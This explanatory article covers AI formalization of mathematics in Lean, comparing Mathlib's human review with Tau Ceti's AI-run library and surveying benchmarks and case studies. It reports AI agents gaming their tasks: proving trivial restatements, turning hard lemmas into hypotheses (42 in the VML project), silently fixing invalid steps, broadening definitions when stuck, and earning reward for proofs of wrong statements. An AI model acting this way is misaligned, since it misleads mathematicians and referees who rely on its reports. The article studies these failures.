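The same difficulty arises with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that already has a formal proof, which the company Axiom announced in 2026. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

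Axiom's statement is five lines long, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Mathlib has few of these groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

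### Is a proof evidence for its definitions?

Buzzard argues that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument works well for some errors. Suppose the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had been mistakenly defined as some other group. The theorem's list would then omit the real Monster, which is a finite simple group, so the statement would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. Mathematicians have long accepted the classification, so an accidental error that removes a group from the list should block the proof.

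If the definition of some family were too broad and added groups to the list, the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove. In the worst case, a condition that every group satisfies would make the classification trivial. Proving a second theorem, that every group on the list is simple, would catch many of these errors. But it would not catch a definition that used the word "simple" to describe the list, since the theorem would then be the tautology that finite simple groups are finite simple groups. Someone has to read the definitions to rule that out.

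The evidence is also weaker if the system that writes the proof can change the definitions, because when it gets stuck, it can easily continue by broadening one. The length of the proof is somewhat reassuring, because a trivial statement would not need a long argument that follows the published one.

For a disproof, the danger is instead a statement that is too strong, since that makes it easier to disprove, as the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results (21%), and for these a successful proof is weaker evidence that the definitions are right. In the four-dimensional case, if the formal definition of "equivalent" were too strict, an ordinary sphere could look like a counterexample.

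The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture comes without a proof or a disproof, so this kind of evidence is not available. People can still test its definitions by proving known facts about them. For the Monster, one test would be to prove that it has the right number of elements.

### How often AI gets the statement wrong

People also make mistakes in formal statements, as the discrepancies in miniF2F showed. AI systems have high error rates when they formalize research-level mathematics. Jana and colleagues cite results from ShadowBench, a 2026 benchmark of 178 research-level examples. The best agent wrote Lean statements that compiled for 61.8% of the examples (about 110), but only 11.2% (about 20) had the right meaning. Running Lean would not reveal the errors in the other 90 or so that compiled.

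Jana and colleagues also built their own benchmark. Its validation set has 771 theorems with informal proofs, taken from a textbook and the longest proofs in the Mizar library. None had a public Lean version to copy. Each system had to translate both the theorem and the proof into Lean. The table gives the percentage of theorems for which at least one of four attempts was semantically correct. AIProver, Numina-Lean-Agent and OpenGauss can each add Lean-specific tools and instructions to a general coding agent.

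| Added to the coding agent | Claude Code | OpenAI's Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9% | 34.1% |
| OpenGauss | 54.3% | 41.9% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 72.5% | 44.5% |
| AIProver | 79.8% | 62.4% |

Running on its own with an open-weight model, AIProver reached 36.7%, compared with 21.5% for OpenGauss and 18.4% for Aristotle. These figures depend on both faithfulness and the ability to produce a proof that Lean accepts. They are also generous, because Lean can identify a valid proof among four attempts at a fixed formal statement, but it may accept all four attempts at a translation, leaving the user to work out which one is faithful.

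Training can encourage the wrong behaviour. If a system that translates theorems earns its reward whenever Lean accepts the result, it earns as much for a proof of the wrong theorem as for a proof of the right one. AIProver's training uses a graded reward instead:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the wrong statement | 0.30 |
| Incomplete proof of the right statement | 0.50 |
| Complete proof of the right statement | over 0.90 |

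The system therefore gains more from getting the statement right than from finishing a proof of something else.

### How well AI can judge a statement

AIProver's training problems come with trusted Lean versions, which makes checking easier. A program can try to prove each of two formal statements from the other. It must use only short, simple proofs, because any two true theorems logically imply each other. Otherwise, it could "deduce" Fermat's Last Theorem from 2 + 2 = 4 by proving the theorem from scratch.

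New mathematics has no trusted Lean version, so developers often have a language model compare the Lean statement with the English one. Even a fairly accurate judge can accept many unfaithful statements when most of the statements it sees are unfaithful. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, for faithful and unfaithful statements alike. Given the 110 ShadowBench statements that compiled, it would accept about 18 of the 20 faithful ones and 9 of the 90 unfaithful ones, so a third of the statements it accepted would be wrong.

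Judging whether a Lean proof follows the informal argument is harder still. Jana and colleagues write that no reliable check exists, and that the available methods depend on language models whose answers can vary between runs. They also cite FaithformBench, another 2026 benchmark, on which AI systems often corrected invalid steps in an informal proof without saying so. These corrections do no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a referee who relied on the Lean version could approve a paper whose written argument is wrong.

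### Recording who has checked what

*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps these questions separate. An author marks theorems in a paper, and an AI agent formalizes them and attaches a status to each. "Formalized" means the Lean file compiles without `sorry`. "Verified" means the proof has also passed a kernel replay, an axiom check and a comparison with the expected formal statement. Only a person can set the third status, "audited", after reading the statement and deciding that it expresses what the paper means.

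The agent reports whether it thinks the Lean statement matches the paper, but Patel and colleagues warn that this is a self-assessment, not an independent check. They cite a run of another system, LeanMarathon, on a topic Mathlib did not cover. The result passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically. In their own case study, on a formula for counting partitions of whole numbers, one agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target, and the mathematician had to correct it.

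Lea removes the "audited" mark if anyone later changes the author's annotation, the Lean code or any project file the code imports. An edit to a definition can change the meaning of a theorem that a person has already approved, even if the text of the theorem stays the same.

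## Mathlib and Tau Ceti: what people still do

A library's maintainers have to look after all of its code, because others will use its definitions and lemmas in new work. Two Lean libraries divide this job between people and AI in nearly opposite ways. In Mathlib, people review every contribution. In Tau Ceti, AI systems write and review all the mathematics, and people decide what the library should cover. Tau Ceti dates from July 2026, according to the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

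### What a library needs besides correct proofs

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. One of their examples is Math Inc.'s AI-written proof about sphere packing in eight dimensions. The mathematicians whose project it built on found that cleaning up the code wasn't worth the effort, so they discarded it and continued with their own version, still with plenty of help from AI.

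Whether others can use a formalization depends mostly on its definitions. For *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) wrote a Lean statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, and gave it to Claude Code with a textbook proof. Claude Code produced about 5,000 lines of Lean with no `sorry`. One of them, a Mathlib expert, then spent a week reviewing the code as a library contribution and found that only one of the agent's 62 definitions was done properly.

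One definition was just a new name for "n is less than the dimension of X". Tactics such as `simp` choose their next step from the way a goal is written, so they may not recognize an ordinary inequality under another name. Other definitions, like some in the Fermat project, covered only the case that the proof needed. Transferring their lemmas to a general version later can be harder than starting over. Many lemmas were also too narrow. In several places the agent set out to prove x = y but proved only "if x = 0, then y = 0", because the rest of the proof needed no more.

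A library also needs a good interface for each object, a small set of lemmas that people can use without knowing how the object is constructed. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the real numbers as an example. Mathlib builds them from sequences, but outside a few files it uses only their general properties, so its maintainers could replace the construction. When the reviewer asked for an interface to one of the main objects in the vanishing theorem, the agent added a new lemma each time a later proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines.

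The agents spent about two weeks responding to the review. They made all the specific changes the reviewer requested to theorem statements, but found hardly any further improvements themselves, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. This was one project with one reviewer, using models from spring 2026.

Finally, somebody has to keep the library working. A new version of Lean or Mathlib can break old proofs, as it did in a fifth of the Fermat project's proof files.

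### Mathlib: people review everything

To add something to Mathlib, a contributor opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can comment on. Automated checks confirm that the code compiles without `sorry`. Anyone may review the pull request, but only a maintainer can give final approval.

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, they must explain which tools they used and how, be able to vouch for all the code they submit, and understand everything an AI wrote. According to the guide, AI-written code as of March 2026 missed Mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and reaching them requires writing Lean by hand. People who want to help without learning Lean are asked not to submit code, because reviewing it would take the maintainers more effort than it saves.

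The maintainers' time was already scarce. In September 2025, Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests, though not all were waiting for a reviewer. Some, for example, depended on other unfinished work. A roadmap from the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library's development, put the review backlog at roughly 300, with a median wait of around two weeks (cited in *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026). The roadmap identified this backlog as the main limit on Mathlib's growth.

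AI makes the imbalance worse, because it speeds up writing much more than reviewing. Some users try to compensate. *Autoformalizing the calculation of π₃(S²)* (2026) describes a topology project in which OpenAI's Codex wrote the code in Agda, another proof assistant. The team does not consider such a project complete until it has contributed to the supporting library. Its members plan to review the code thoroughly themselves before asking the library's maintainers to look at it.

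### Tau Ceti: people write the plans

People control two of Tau Ceti's three main repositories. One holds the roadmaps, which are mostly text and describe what to formalize. The other holds the rubrics for reviewing code. AI systems control the third, which contains the Lean library. Anyone who finds a mistake there can raise an issue, but an AI fixes it.

Tau Ceti's documentation sets out how a contribution reaches the library:

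1. An AI agent chooses an item from a roadmap, avoiding items that other contributors have claimed, and writes the code.
2. Automated checks look for errors and bad style. They also reject most pull requests with more than 3,000 new lines.
3. AI reviewers apply the rubrics, which cover correctness, generality, naming and reuse, among other things. The rubrics tell them to hunt for wrong or empty statements.
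4. The reviewers approve the code, request changes or block it, and the agent can revise its work or respond to their comments.

The contributors pay for the AI that writes the code. Lean FRO's roadmap for the period to February 2027 lists partial differential equations and reductive algebraic groups among the current subjects.

Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and depends on its code, but contributes nothing back. Mathlib's contributors may adapt material from Tau Ceti. A program checks hourly for a newer version of Mathlib, and agents repair whatever the update breaks. Under a looser proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, there would have been no human review, and each upgrade would have deleted every file that no longer compiled. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman worried that large parts of such a library would regularly vanish.

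By November 2026, Tau Ceti had 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino compared the code of the two libraries, and also measured the one-off proofs that Mathlib's community keeps outside the main library:

| Measure | Mathlib | Mathlib's one-off proofs | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts proved inside a proof, per theorem | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Declarations that other files cannot use | 1.1% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
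| Instances | 10.7% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23% | 19% | 44% |

A fact proved inside a proof, usually with `have`, is not available to any other theorem. An instance records that an object belongs to a general class. Once the integers have a ring instance, for example, Lean can apply every theorem about rings to them.

Explicit arguments are those a user has to supply. The lemma `even_of_sq` from the √2 sketch has three, so the main proof cites it as `even_of_sq m n h`. Lean could infer m and n from the equation h, so in a library people would normally be able to write just `even_of_sq h`.

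Tau Ceti's proofs contain about four times as many internal facts per theorem as Mathlib's, but so do people's one-off proofs. That difference may come from the purpose of the code, not from who wrote it. Purpose does not explain the differences in the other three rows, but Mathlib has had years of reorganization and Tau Ceti only a few months. Asher and Pellegrino have not tested whether their measures match what maintainers mean by quality.

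### Mathematicians at work with the models

Most mathematicians who use these tools are not building a library. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking a Lean course in the autumn of 2025, in which he thinks he was probably the worst student. About ten hours of classes were still enough for him to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly. He and a collaborator started in February 2026 and had two joint papers in Lean within a month. More than a dozen people in their field have since done the same.

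Taylor sometimes lets the model do nearly everything, to check quickly that a theorem is correct. At other times he guides the definitions and statements, which helps him explore how a proof or a whole field fits together. He also uses formal proofs as checkpoints. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six separate parts, and once Lean has accepted one of them, he can take more risks with the rest. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, which he wrote with Liehr and Muñoz-Lahoz, gives prompts for papers of up to 150 pages that need no background beyond Mathlib. It also explains to mathematicians how to read Lean statements.

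The Numina team used more expert help to formalize a new result on the Brascamp-Lieb inequalities, which concern integrals of products of functions. A contributor to the paper by Liu and colleagues had proved the result in a 2025 preprint. He worked with a Lean expert and Numina-Lean-Agent on and off for just under two weeks, and they produced over 8,000 lines. The agent drafted a blueprint, and the two experts edited it and wrote hints. The agent also added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. At one point it failed completely because it could not convert real numbers to Lean's type for nonnegative real numbers. It finished the proof only after the plan was changed to handle these conversions in advance.

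The agent could also correct false statements. One lemma, about spaces of dimension zero, was false as written, so the agent added the assumption that a number β was 0. This did no harm because the main theorem excludes dimension zero, but adding assumptions is also the easiest way to avoid proving something.

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes a Lean proof that a plasma in a steady state has the same bell-shaped distribution of velocities everywhere, no electric field and a constant magnetic field. Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the informal proof, which needed no mathematical corrections. Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean in ten days, with Ilin as the only supervisor. When a lemma was difficult, Claude tended to make it an assumption of the main theorem instead of proving it. After four days the theorem had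 42 assumptions. Ilin complained to Claude that it kept "adding hypotheses that are actually lemmas to be proven", and eventually got the number down to 12.

Ilin wrote no code but spent about 50 hours supervising and sent 229 prompts. Claude passed 220 lemmas to Aristotle, which proved 111 and showed that 28 were false. Ilin considers the disproofs arguably more valuable than the proofs, because they caught mistakes early.

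The theorem statement still contained one mistake when Ilin announced the result. The theorem was meant to cover functions that can be differentiated any number of times, but the Lean symbol in the statement required them to be analytic, which is stricter. Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, noticed this in the only line he had checked. The corrected theorem requires only two or three derivatives, so it is stronger than the original. Gouëzel also suggested proving that the 12 assumptions can all hold at once, since a theorem with contradictory assumptions would apply to nothing.

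While Lea's agent is working, the mathematician can edit the proof, rewrite part of the blueprint or refuse an action. Patel and colleagues used Lea in a case study on a formula based on Durfee squares. If the parts of a partition such as 8 = 4 + 3 + 1 are drawn as rows of dots, its Durfee square is the largest square that fits in the top left corner. Here it is 2 by 2, with 2 + 1 dots left over on the right and 1 below. Counting the possible leftovers for each size of square gives the formula.

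The mathematician explained this in a few chat messages. When Lea proposed its own representation of a partition, the mathematician told it to use Mathlib's so that the result would fit the existing library. Lea asked the mathematician to confirm every new core definition, and most of the mathematician's 28 messages did so.

| Project | Definitions | Proof plan | Lean code | Check of the statement |
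|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's papers | AI, sometimes with Taylor's guidance | The papers | AI | Taylor |
| Brascamp-Lieb | Experts and agent | The preprint, then a joint blueprint | Mostly the agent; experts simplified it | Experts (no separate check reported) |
| VML | Claude, directed by Ilin | Gemini | Claude and Aristotle | Ilin, then Gouëzel |
| Durfee squares | Lea, with the mathematician's approval | The mathematician's outline | Lea | The mathematician |

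### Necessity and choice

People in these projects still had to do some tasks that the models did badly. The clearest example is choosing definitions that others can reuse. Another is keeping unnecessary assumptions out of the theorem, which takes someone who understands the proof well enough to notice them. These weaknesses may not last, since Taylor reports that autoformalized code was extremely poor in February 2026 and had improved dramatically by November.

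Planning the proof is becoming optional for people. Gemini planned the VML proof, and Ju and colleagues report that their agent Archon formalized one research-level result with no help and another after a one-sentence hint. But many mathematicians want to keep doing the planning. In a survey that Patel and colleagues cite, 81.7% of students and researchers preferred full or partial human control over formalization. Two thirds wanted to keep control of the overall strategy and delegate the mechanical parts. Miller (2026) worked this way in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, choosing the scope of the definitions and steering how the proof was split while an AI wrote it.

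People also choose what to formalize and organize it so that others can understand it. Tau Ceti's founders explicitly leave curation and clarity to people and to libraries such as Mathlib. They have also promised to delete material that gets in the way of a student's project, a promise unrelated to what AI can do. Taylor rarely formalizes by hand, but he thinks that doing so to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem.

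Checking the statement belongs partly to each group. A better model could catch an error like the one Gouëzel found. But Lea once proposed a true theorem about partitions that wasn't the one the mathematician wanted, and only the mathematician could say which theorem was intended.

### Should AI review AI-written mathematics?

The main argument for AI review is that people cannot keep up. One person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need more than three years of full-time work to read Tau Ceti, which would have grown in the meantime. Lean already checks the proofs, so a poor review usually leads to awkward code, which agents can fix later, rather than a false theorem. The vanishing-theorem project suggests that agents respond well to specific criticism. In the VML project, Claude found false assumptions and unused code when it reviewed its own work.

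The main argument against using models as reviewers is that they have been bad at it. Xie and colleagues gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, 1,000 versions of real Mathlib contributions, all of which compiled. Half were the versions that Mathlib accepted. The others were earlier versions that their contributors later revised, or contributions that Mathlib never accepted. Codex approved 92% of the accepted versions but rejected only 12% of the others, so it would give little protection against weak contributions. Its average accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing. The test is somewhat unfair, because a contribution can fail for reasons that don't appear in the code, and stronger models have since come out.

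Reviewers may also share the writer's blind spots. Claude's repeated reviews missed the error in the VML statement, and so did Ilin. It took someone who knew Mathlib's conventions to find it. The most serious danger is a wrong definition, which Lean cannot detect. Tau Ceti's founders acknowledge that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They hope that using these definitions to prove more theorems will expose the errors, and they are working on tools to help people audit long chains of definitions.

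Avigad and colleagues worry about wasted money and lasting damage to research if AI fills large libraries that nobody uses. Tau Ceti limits the risk to Mathlib because nothing moves from Tau Ceti to Mathlib unless a person adapts it and Mathlib's reviewers approve it. Tau Ceti's developers are also building a system in which people and AI judges compare reviews of the same code to find out which models and rubrics work best.
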